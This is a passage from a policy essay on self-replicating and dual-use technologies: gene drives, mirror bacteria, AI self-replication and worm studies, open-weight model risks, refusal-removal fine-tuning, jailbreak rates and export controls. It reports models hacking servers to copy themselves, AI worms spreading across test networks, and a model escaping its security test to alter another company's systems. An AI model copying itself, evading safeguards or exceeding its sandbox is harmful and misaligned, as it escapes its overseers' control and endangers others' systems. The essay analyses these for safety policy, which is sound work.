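A gene drive is a piece of DNA that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) describes a design in which the drive encodes the gene-editing enzyme Cas9. The enzyme cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap. The organism then has two copies and passes one to nearly all its offspring.

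If copying always works and the drive does no harm to its carriers, an offspring lacks the drive only if both parents lack it. The share of mosquitoes without it is therefore squared each generation. If 1% carry the drive at first, that share is 0.99^(2^n) after n generations. After seven generations 72% carry the drive, and after nine generations over 99% do, whereas an ordinary harmless gene would stay at 1%.

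A gene drive could spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2017) puts the disease's toll in 2015 at about 212 million infections and a death every minute. But a drive that disrupts fertility could wipe out a species, and any drive is almost certain to cross borders.

#### Why they published before building one

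Esvelt and colleagues published their design before anyone had built a Cas9 drive. They argued that "full transparency and early engagement with the public" would best serve responsible development. People who share an ecosystem cannot opt out of what someone releases into it, so they need to know about the plan while they can still object.

Secrecy would also have hidden little. The biologist Austin Burt had described drives based on other enzymes more than ten years earlier, and Esvelt and colleagues noted that any laboratory skilled with Cas9 could try using it instead. Some published designs could already make a species extinct, so work on controls was urgent. The 2014 paper proposed ways to reverse a drive's genetic changes, though doing so might not undo the ecological damage.

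The argument depends heavily on how gene drives spread. They work only in species that reproduce sexually, and they take generations to spread. Nine generations take less than a year in mosquitoes, at a month each, but would take more than two centuries in humans. Scientists can also detect a drive by sequencing wild insects. Gene drives would therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who wanted to do quick, hidden harm.

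Transparency does not guarantee consent. In 2017 *How should the applications of genome editing be assessed and regulated?* recommended phased research, with public engagement in the countries most likely to use gene drives. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop work there, days after the group released genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The government was able to refuse before a drive had spread across its territory, as Esvelt and colleagues' argument requires, though supporters of the research may see the refusal as a drawback of openness.

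### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a living cell with the handedness of these molecules reversed.

BBC Science Focus reports that mirror molecules could be useful as drugs, partly because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. The same qualities would be alarming in a bacterium. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. They might also resist natural predators, leaving little to stop them from multiplying.

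In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They thought someone could build a mirror bacterium within a few decades, according to The New York Times (2024). One of them, Kate Adamala, had previously worked toward making mirror cells. The group recommended against any research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported.

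Mirror life is the strongest case for treating self-replication as a dividing line. The United Nations University rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Both involve much the same chemistry, but a harmful mirror drug affects the patients who take it, while a single escaped mirror cell could multiply into a population.

Yet the scientists made the danger public. Their report may have given someone a bad idea, but laboratories working toward a mirror cell for innocent reasons can't stop because of a danger they don't know about. As long as building a mirror cell requires many difficult advances, a public warning probably prevents more harm than it causes. That could change if the remaining steps become easy.

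#### From warning to policy

By 2026 the warning had gained wide support but had led to few binding rules. At a 2025 conference on biotechnology, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

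Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because a determined person could ignore it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the government to start on legislation and treaties now, since both take a long time, and not to rely heavily on countermeasures. There is some precedent for turning restraint into rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that US oversight policies followed flu researchers' voluntary pause.

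### Tests of AI self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working copy of itself, including weights and software, on other machines without human supervision. Tests mostly measure whether a model can do this when told to, not whether it would try unprompted.

RepliBench, published in 2025, separately tests the skills a model needs to copy itself: obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. Because the skills were tested separately, this did not show that a model could combine them. Later in 2025,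 Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues found in *SOCK* that models had trouble retaining context and coordinating several agents, which made lasting replication difficult.

Air and colleagues then tested the whole process. Each model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy an AI model and its software there, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding refusals, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The Claude models could not reach their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single high-end processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread to three more machines, across three continents in all, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

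These percentages are success rates per attempt, not values of R. At 33%, a copy needs about three attempts to produce one successor on average. A larger Qwen model's rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 6% on the third, where a copy would need about 17 attempts. The researchers supplied the targets, which had no firewalls or intrusion detection. They expect that on the real Internet, the main obstacle would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors.

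#### Worms that adapt

In two later studies, agents had to find their own way through a network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues ran a worm powered by a small open-weight model on an isolated network of 33 machines. In a week it copied itself to an average of 20 of them. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stops it. This one devised a different attack for each machine and exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. It also used its victims' processors, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

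But it spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues explain that each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have limited its spread considerably.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined cheap devices such as television boxes. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but could not reliably combine them. The researchers projected that small models would catch up by the end of 2026. They expect a worm of this kind to take days to double in number. At three days per doubling, it would spread from one device to a million in 60 days.

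Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He objected that the test machines required no password and that the researchers had instructed the programs to spread. He is right that the experiment doesn't show a worm spreading through defended devices, but many cheap devices are poorly secured, and an attacker would give the same instruction.

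Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that large models are hard to move unnoticed because copying hundreds of gigabytes creates suspicious traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. This traffic is easier to notice on a closely watched company network than at a business that moves large AI models every day, and copying smaller models creates less of it.

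There is less evidence that AI systems will copy themselves on their own initiative. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025. In another study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and a task that put them under pressure. A person who deliberately releases an AI worm seems the more immediate danger.

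AI copies also change differently from germs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can evolve by copying and mutating their weights. But selection also lowers their mutation rate, possibly to zero, which would stop their evolution. An AI worm may therefore adapt to each target by reasoning while its weights stay the same, which would at least give defenders a fixed file to look for.

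#### What the researchers shared

Air and colleagues put their prompts, setup scripts and test environment online. Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code, its tools and the name of the model. They left out features that would have hidden the worm, consulted Canadian authorities, and are arranging access for vetted researchers. They plan to publish the test network so others can try out defenses.

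Both choices are defensible. Air's team used general-purpose tools against easy targets, so its code probably adds little to what attackers have. Guan's team found that specialized software made a weak model much more dangerous, and it withheld that software. The secret may not last, since the team thinks similar research is probably underway elsewhere, including among criminals.

### What self-replication predicts about policy

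The cases differ in how much time defenders have, whether they would notice the spread, and whether they could reverse it.

| | Speed | Would defenders notice? | Could they reverse it? | What to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worm | Hours to days | Usually, once machines fail | Mostly, by cleaning and patching | Flaws and fixes, but not working code |
| Gene drive in mosquitoes | Months to years | Yes, if they sequence wild insects | Perhaps, with a second drive | The plan, before anyone builds it |
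| Mirror bacterium | Unknown | Possibly too late | Probably not | The danger, but no work toward building one |
| AI worm on cheap devices | Days per doubling | Few owners would | With difficulty, as there is no central off switch | Test results and defenses, with the worm itself gated |

Self-replication is a good guide to how to handle a working copy of a technology. Releasing one can start an outbreak, by accident as easily as on purpose, so people who have one should contain it even if they trust everyone in the building. But self-replication is a poor guide to whether they should publish what they know. Kevin Esvelt favored full disclosure for gene drives, has argued for withholding information that would help someone start a pandemic, and signed the public warning against mirror life. Although all three threats can replicate, they differ in how fast they spread and how well anyone could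 respond, so these positions are consistent.

AI companies have also moved away from using self-replication as a threshold. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes are partly reasonable because copying alone does no damage, but the companies made them just as success rates at replication were climbing from almost nothing. A more useful threshold would be whether each copy of a model makes more than one further copy on average, on networks with ordinary defenses. Tests on deliberately vulnerable machines can't establish that.

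## Should powerful AI models be free to download?

An open-weight AI model raises the computing and biology disputes together, because the same weights can be used to repair a hospital's software, look for flaws in someone else's, and explain why a virus culture failed. A journal editor can print a vaccine study and leave out a dangerous protocol, but a developer who posts a model's weights publishes all of its skills at once. The benefits of sharing some of those skills would clearly outweigh the harms, but sharing others might do far more harm than good.

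Open models give users privacy and control, and they are also cheap. According to AISI, one long simulated hacking run, priced at the developers' advertised rates, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices help a thief as much as they help a town council that wants to test its own network.

### Why refusals don't bind whoever holds the weights

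Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A closed service backs up this training with filters, monitoring and bans, but these don't come with a downloaded model. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but they are stored in the same numbers as everything else it has learned, and anyone who has the file can change those numbers.

Refusal training also leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research which found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the existing methods consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight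 LLMs*, report that OpenAI's researchers produced a version of the company's open-weight model that refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before.

A model's refusal rate therefore gives some indication of how it responds to ordinary users, but very little of what a determined attacker could get from it. Testers should evaluate the version an attacker could create by modifying the model.

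People can get past a closed model's refusals too. In tests described in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns got Muse Spark, the closed model that Meta launched in April 2026, to break content rules 44.6% of the time. The figure was 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were tested without the extra filters used in products, and the tests covered all kinds of forbidden content, most of it far less serious than weapons. Still, the results narrow the difference between open and closed models. The remaining difference is that a closed model's developer can respond when people find ways around its rules. Outside testers found a handful of these for Muse Spark, and Meta closed most of them before launch. Moonshot cannot make such fixes to copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers.

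### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20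 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws through which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The 76% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 could often start an attack but rarely finish one. Still, it completed the whole network attack once, and AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real targets because nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had built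 a path through it.

K3's release added risk compared with earlier open-weight models, but not compared with closed ones. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking until then, had scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average, so K3 gave anyone who wanted a model without safeguards a better one. The release would still have passed NTIA's 2024 standard, which counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds every baseline, including closed models.

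That result is hard to accept because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which most customers can't do. K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For an attacker with no special access, K3 may well have been a better tool than a closed model with its safeguards on. The Decoder reported that Moonshot published the weights as planned, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model.

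### What a few months' delay is worth

AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that did about as well, and estimated from these pairs that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The last row of the table adds a result from December 2026.

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model it roughly matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
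| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

The true gap may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models. The simulated networks are also weaker evidence than the short tasks, because AISI has only a few networks, compared with 70 short tasks.

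A model can be only a few months behind its closed rivals and still be much less capable. In July, one scored less than half as much as its closed rivals, which had just made some unusually large jumps. A competitor a few months behind can also catch up suddenly, and Moonshot did. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and the model's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

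Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to rank them. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither could break into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. These networks had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones but still no human defenders. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and a successful attack cost about $42.

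In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. Within about five months, anyone in the world could download a comparable model. Restricting the leading closed models therefore delayed open access to similar capabilities by about that long, at least for hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open equivalents in 2027.

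A delay helps defenders only as much as they use it. Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos, is the best available indication of what they can do with the extra time. In nearly seven months, the maintainers of open-source projects patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Companies such as Microsoft, which have their own engineers and access to the model, probably did better. A clinic that runs old software and has no security staff may have gained nothing. A five-month delay is useful, but most of the benefit so far seems to have gone to organizations that were already well defended. Paying for more repairs might do as much good as lengthening the delay.

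It is also hard for any one company to delay attackers' access to these skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, attackers could have used DeepSeek's. This is a better excuse than "someone else will publish it anyway", because DeepSeek had already published. But it also means that the capable developer most willing to publish determines how soon everyone gets these skills.

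None of this can be extended to biology, because AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Even if the gap were the same in biology, five months would be less useful, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that an outsider could make. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps a few million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version further on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking.

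They compared the biology version with two baselines, including o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. The hacking version was weaker than o3.

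The other baseline was open-weight models that people could already download. The altered gpt-oss was usually the most capable, though not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points when R1 could also browse the web. Because the researchers had not retrained the rival models in the same way, they probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. They concluded that the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released the model. It kept the altered versions private and described its methods only in outline.

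Using both baselines was a good idea, because a fixed ceiling keeps risk from gradually rising from one open model to the next, if it is set at the right level. OpenAI's ceiling seems to have been about right for 2025, since the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from that summer's leading models. The weakness is that OpenAI set the ceiling, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

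The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows how to test an open-weight model but provides little evidence about models released a year later, which start out much more capable and are therefore closer to any fixed limit on capability.

### Muse Spark

Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights since it launched its Llama models in 2023, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark would power Meta's own products and that a few partners would get a private preview, which made it even more closed than rival models that anyone could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

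Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three categories by the risk they pose without safeguards. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of a list of catastrophes, such as a small group with moderate skill making a known biological weapon. Meta may deploy such a model only with safeguards that demonstrably reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if it could make such a catastrophe possible where nothing else would, or if continuing to develop it is dangerous. The framework counts only harms that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, which is a form of the marginal-risk test.

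Meta put Muse Spark in the high category for chemical and biological risks. The model did substantially better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that it would help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent. Meta then added safeguards, including refusals on dangerous topics, systems to catch people who persist, and long-term monitoring of users. It judged the remaining risk acceptable with these safeguards in place.

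Several of those safeguards work only while the model runs on Meta's computers. Meta also left malicious retraining out of its assessment because it assumed that users would not have the weights. So the findings Meta used to approve Muse Spark as a service would not be enough to approve it for download. The framework requires Meta to update its risk report if it moves a model from closed to open release, and Meta would presumably have to run a test like OpenAI's.

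The findings would justify keeping the weights private, but they may not have been Meta's reason for doing so. Meta had spent heavily on its new AI laboratory, and Fortune notes that competitors had earned more than Meta by selling access to closed models while Meta gave Llama away. By August, Meta was promoting open models again.

Meta's own figures are also a reason to doubt how much this closure could achieve. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that correspond to the hardest parts of a real attack.

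| Tasks | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The same open-weight model scored highest among the open models in all three rows. Muse Spark was tested with its refusals in place, which may have lowered its results. But if the results are roughly right, a model about as useful to a bioterrorist as Muse Spark, which Meta rated high-risk, was already free to download in April 2026. People who trust these tests should worry more about the open model than about Muse Spark, though those who think laboratory skill is still the main obstacle will be less alarmed by either.

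Safeguards on closed models can also block legitimate requests. In Meta's tests, the faster version of its assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 11% for Muse Spark without the additional filters. A security team with an urgent problem could easily be refused, as Hugging Face's investigators were by other companies' models in July.

### Models trained on biology itself

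Biological design tools learn biology from DNA, proteins and laboratory measurements, whereas chatbots learn it from text. Researchers use the design tools to predict the effect of a mutation or to design a new protein. Most of these tools come from universities, where researchers normally publish the model along with the paper. Epoch AI surveyed about 375 biological models in early 2025 and found that roughly 3% had any safeguards.

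Refusals make little sense for such a tool, because it receives a sequence with no stated purpose. The developers of Evo 2, a large open model trained on genomes from across the living world, instead excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, so the model could still help design treatments that use them. But many human virus sequences are public, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 on them.

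Controls on data would have to begin before the data are public. A proposal of February 2026 would sort pathogen data into five levels. The great majority of biological data would stay open at the lowest level, and the strictest controls would apply to data that connect changes in a virus to traits such as how easily it spreads. This resembles Smith and Sandbrink's plan for gated virus databases, with the further justification that a table of measurements few people could interpret on their own may be what a model needs to learn those connections. The plan can do little about data that are already public, so its value depends on how much future models will learn from new experiments.

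### Leaving the danger out of training

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal information it never learned, so filtering the training data is especially attractive for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most careful test of this approach.

Their filter first searched every document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology and kept the more than 90% that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI model then screened the rest for documents to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it, and gave them multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons.

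The filtered models knew much less about those subjects and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) from relevant texts, enough to fill over 2,000 books. Other safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. Collecting that much text and paying for the retraining would be a real obstacle, though a wealthy attacker could overcome it. The retraining used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

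Attackers can more easily supply the missing information along with the question. A filtered model that can search the web or read an attached paper can still use what it finds there. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with another safeguard that helped against this, but every defense they tried failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. Filtering therefore works better for information that is hard to find than for information in public papers.

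It is also uncertain how well the result holds for larger models, because a more capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in the experiment.

#### Two filters in commercial models

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology, but it wasn't. Halving a subject's share of the data is much milder than removing it, since a model trained on 50 copies of a fact instead of 100 will probably still learn it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against partial cuts than against filtering in general.

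Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this filtering and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The filtering thus removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the filtered model still matched Mythos 5 in December.

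Timing may be part of the explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much further training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The larger problem is that breaking into software uses much the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that understands a program well enough to fix a flaw has most of what it needs to exploit it. Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, some of which come only from experiments, so a filter has specific material to remove.

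#### What the filter takes from honest users

Even in biology, it is easier to filter out a whole subject than only its harmful uses. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce *unrelated* abilities, but a model with little information about how viruses escape the immune system is of little use to someone designing a vaccine against them. Most people would still get nearly all of the filtered model's benefits, and the loss would fall mainly on virologists.

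A developer could avoid much of this by training two models, a filtered one for everyone and an unfiltered one for vetted laboratories, but that is expensive at the largest sizes. Modular training is meant to produce both from one training run. The developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate part of the network, deletes that part before publishing the weights, and restricts access to the complete model. This works only if the dangerous knowledge stays in that part. Biology overlaps with chemistry, medicine and ordinary laboratory technique, so some of the knowledge may end up elsewhere in the network. Anyone with the published weights can also try to restore what is missing through further training or supply it in documents.

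For biology, filtering training data still looks like the best compromise for a developer who wants to publish a powerful general model, particularly if the developer also tests the model by attacking it before release, as OpenAI did. Filtering would make little difference to hacking, where the choice is closer to all or nothing. The developer also has to decide early whether to filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, when nobody can know exactly how capable the finished model will be.

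## Can limits on release be defined and enforced?

Most of the restraint described so far has been voluntary. For example, OpenAI attacked its own model before publishing it, and Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. To require such restraint, a government has to write a rule that defines which releases are dangerous, and then enforce it against people who don't want to follow it.

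### Publication takes an item off the list

Limits on release could start from export controls, which already list dual-use items. American controls cover information as well as goods. Lawfare explains that if a laboratory in Boston shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats that as an export to the colleague's home country.

But the same rules generally exempt information that is published or on its way to publication. A scientist might need a license to email a colleague abroad a method for producing a listed pathogen, but not to post the method publicly. The exemption also covers submitting a manuscript to a foreign journal, so an American in Ron Fouchier's position would probably not have needed the license that the Dutch government demanded for his bird flu paper.

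There are reasons to exempt published information from export controls. Requiring a license to transfer information that anyone can look up achieves nothing, and requiring one for publication looks like censorship, a problem the Bernstein case raised but did not settle. The exemption has a few exceptions. For example, a file that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun stays controlled even if someone posts it online. That precedent may matter for AI, because model weights are also closer to a working machine than to a description of one.

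In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which keeps the results of "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires restricting federally funded work, the government has to classify it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters.

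NSDD-189 requires officials to make a clear choice between classifying a result and leaving it alone. But classification is crude and limited in scope. Outside nuclear research, it generally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not cover a company's AI model or a privately funded virus experiment.

Under American law, the dual-use label determines which transfers need a license, but not what people may publish.

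### Biology's lists of exceptions

The National Research Council's 2004 report, often called the Fink report after the geneticist who led the committee, tried to say which experiments were different. It named seven kinds that deserved review, those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
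- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox experiment fits the first item and the bird flu experiments fit the fourth. The assembly of poliovirus from mail-order DNA, which had caused an uproar two years earlier, doesn't clearly fit any item, because the scientists copied a known virus without changing it.

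In March 2012, during the bird flu dispute, the US government adopted a policy on dual-use research of concern in federally funded laboratories. A project needed review only if it involved at least one of 15 listed germs and toxins and at least one of seven listed effects, which included reconstructing an extinct germ. Laboratories could easily check whether a project was covered, but mousepox was not on the list, so the policy would not have required review of the mousepox experiment that had started the debate. If a funding agency thought a project's risks were unmanageable, it could classify the work, stop funding it or ask the researchers to redact their paper, but it could not simply forbid publication.

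A broader policy, issued in 2024, covered many more agents and added a category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, much like those of 2012. It has no list of agents and instead covers only work that could cause "significant societal consequences". Agencies had to suspend federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready, and the White House science office had 120 days to write one. The office missed its September 2025 deadline, leaving laboratories with a broad definition and no detailed guidance on how to apply it.

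Twenty years of drafting rules have not removed the need for judgment. A list of germs is clear but misses whatever nobody thought to include, as happened with mousepox. A list of outcomes misses less, but somebody still has to estimate how large the consequences might be, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The lists are still useful for deciding which projects deserve a closer look. They are enforced mainly through federal grants, so they have much less effect on a company that pays for its own experiments.

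### What triggers the AI rules

AI rules have the same difficulty, and governments have tried several triggers.

#### The United States

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American rule on model weights, which required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The rule exempted any model whose weights were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post on the rule, points out that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. A developer could have escaped the rule by publishing a model's weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

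The next attempt covered two named models and had no general trigger. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to NCUSCR, a group that promotes US-China exchange, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it depends on, as a controlled item. The government later lifted the controls.

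The letter's legal basis was questionable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that Commerce had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. But the letter treated remote use of a model as a controlled release. The government had also used its strongest tool on models that their developer could switch off within hours, and the same letter would have achieved very little against a published model.

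The current US approach relies on the classified hacking tests in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated June 2. Developers can volunteer to let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose with the government. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers the arrangement voluntary in name only because a company that refuses may face export controls, and Conner calls it a de facto licensing system.

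The framework that officials showed to companies in August reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted at the time that such models did not yet match the best closed American ones. That gap was a reasonable basis for an exemption, but by December AISI had found that an open-weight model was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, one of the two models the government had considered too dangerous for foreigners to use.

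MacCarthy illustrates the exemption's effect with two Meta models. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then announced plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported framework, the government would review a model like Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can withdraw, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't withdraw once the weights were published. If anything, the government should review the open model rather than the closed one.

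#### The European Union

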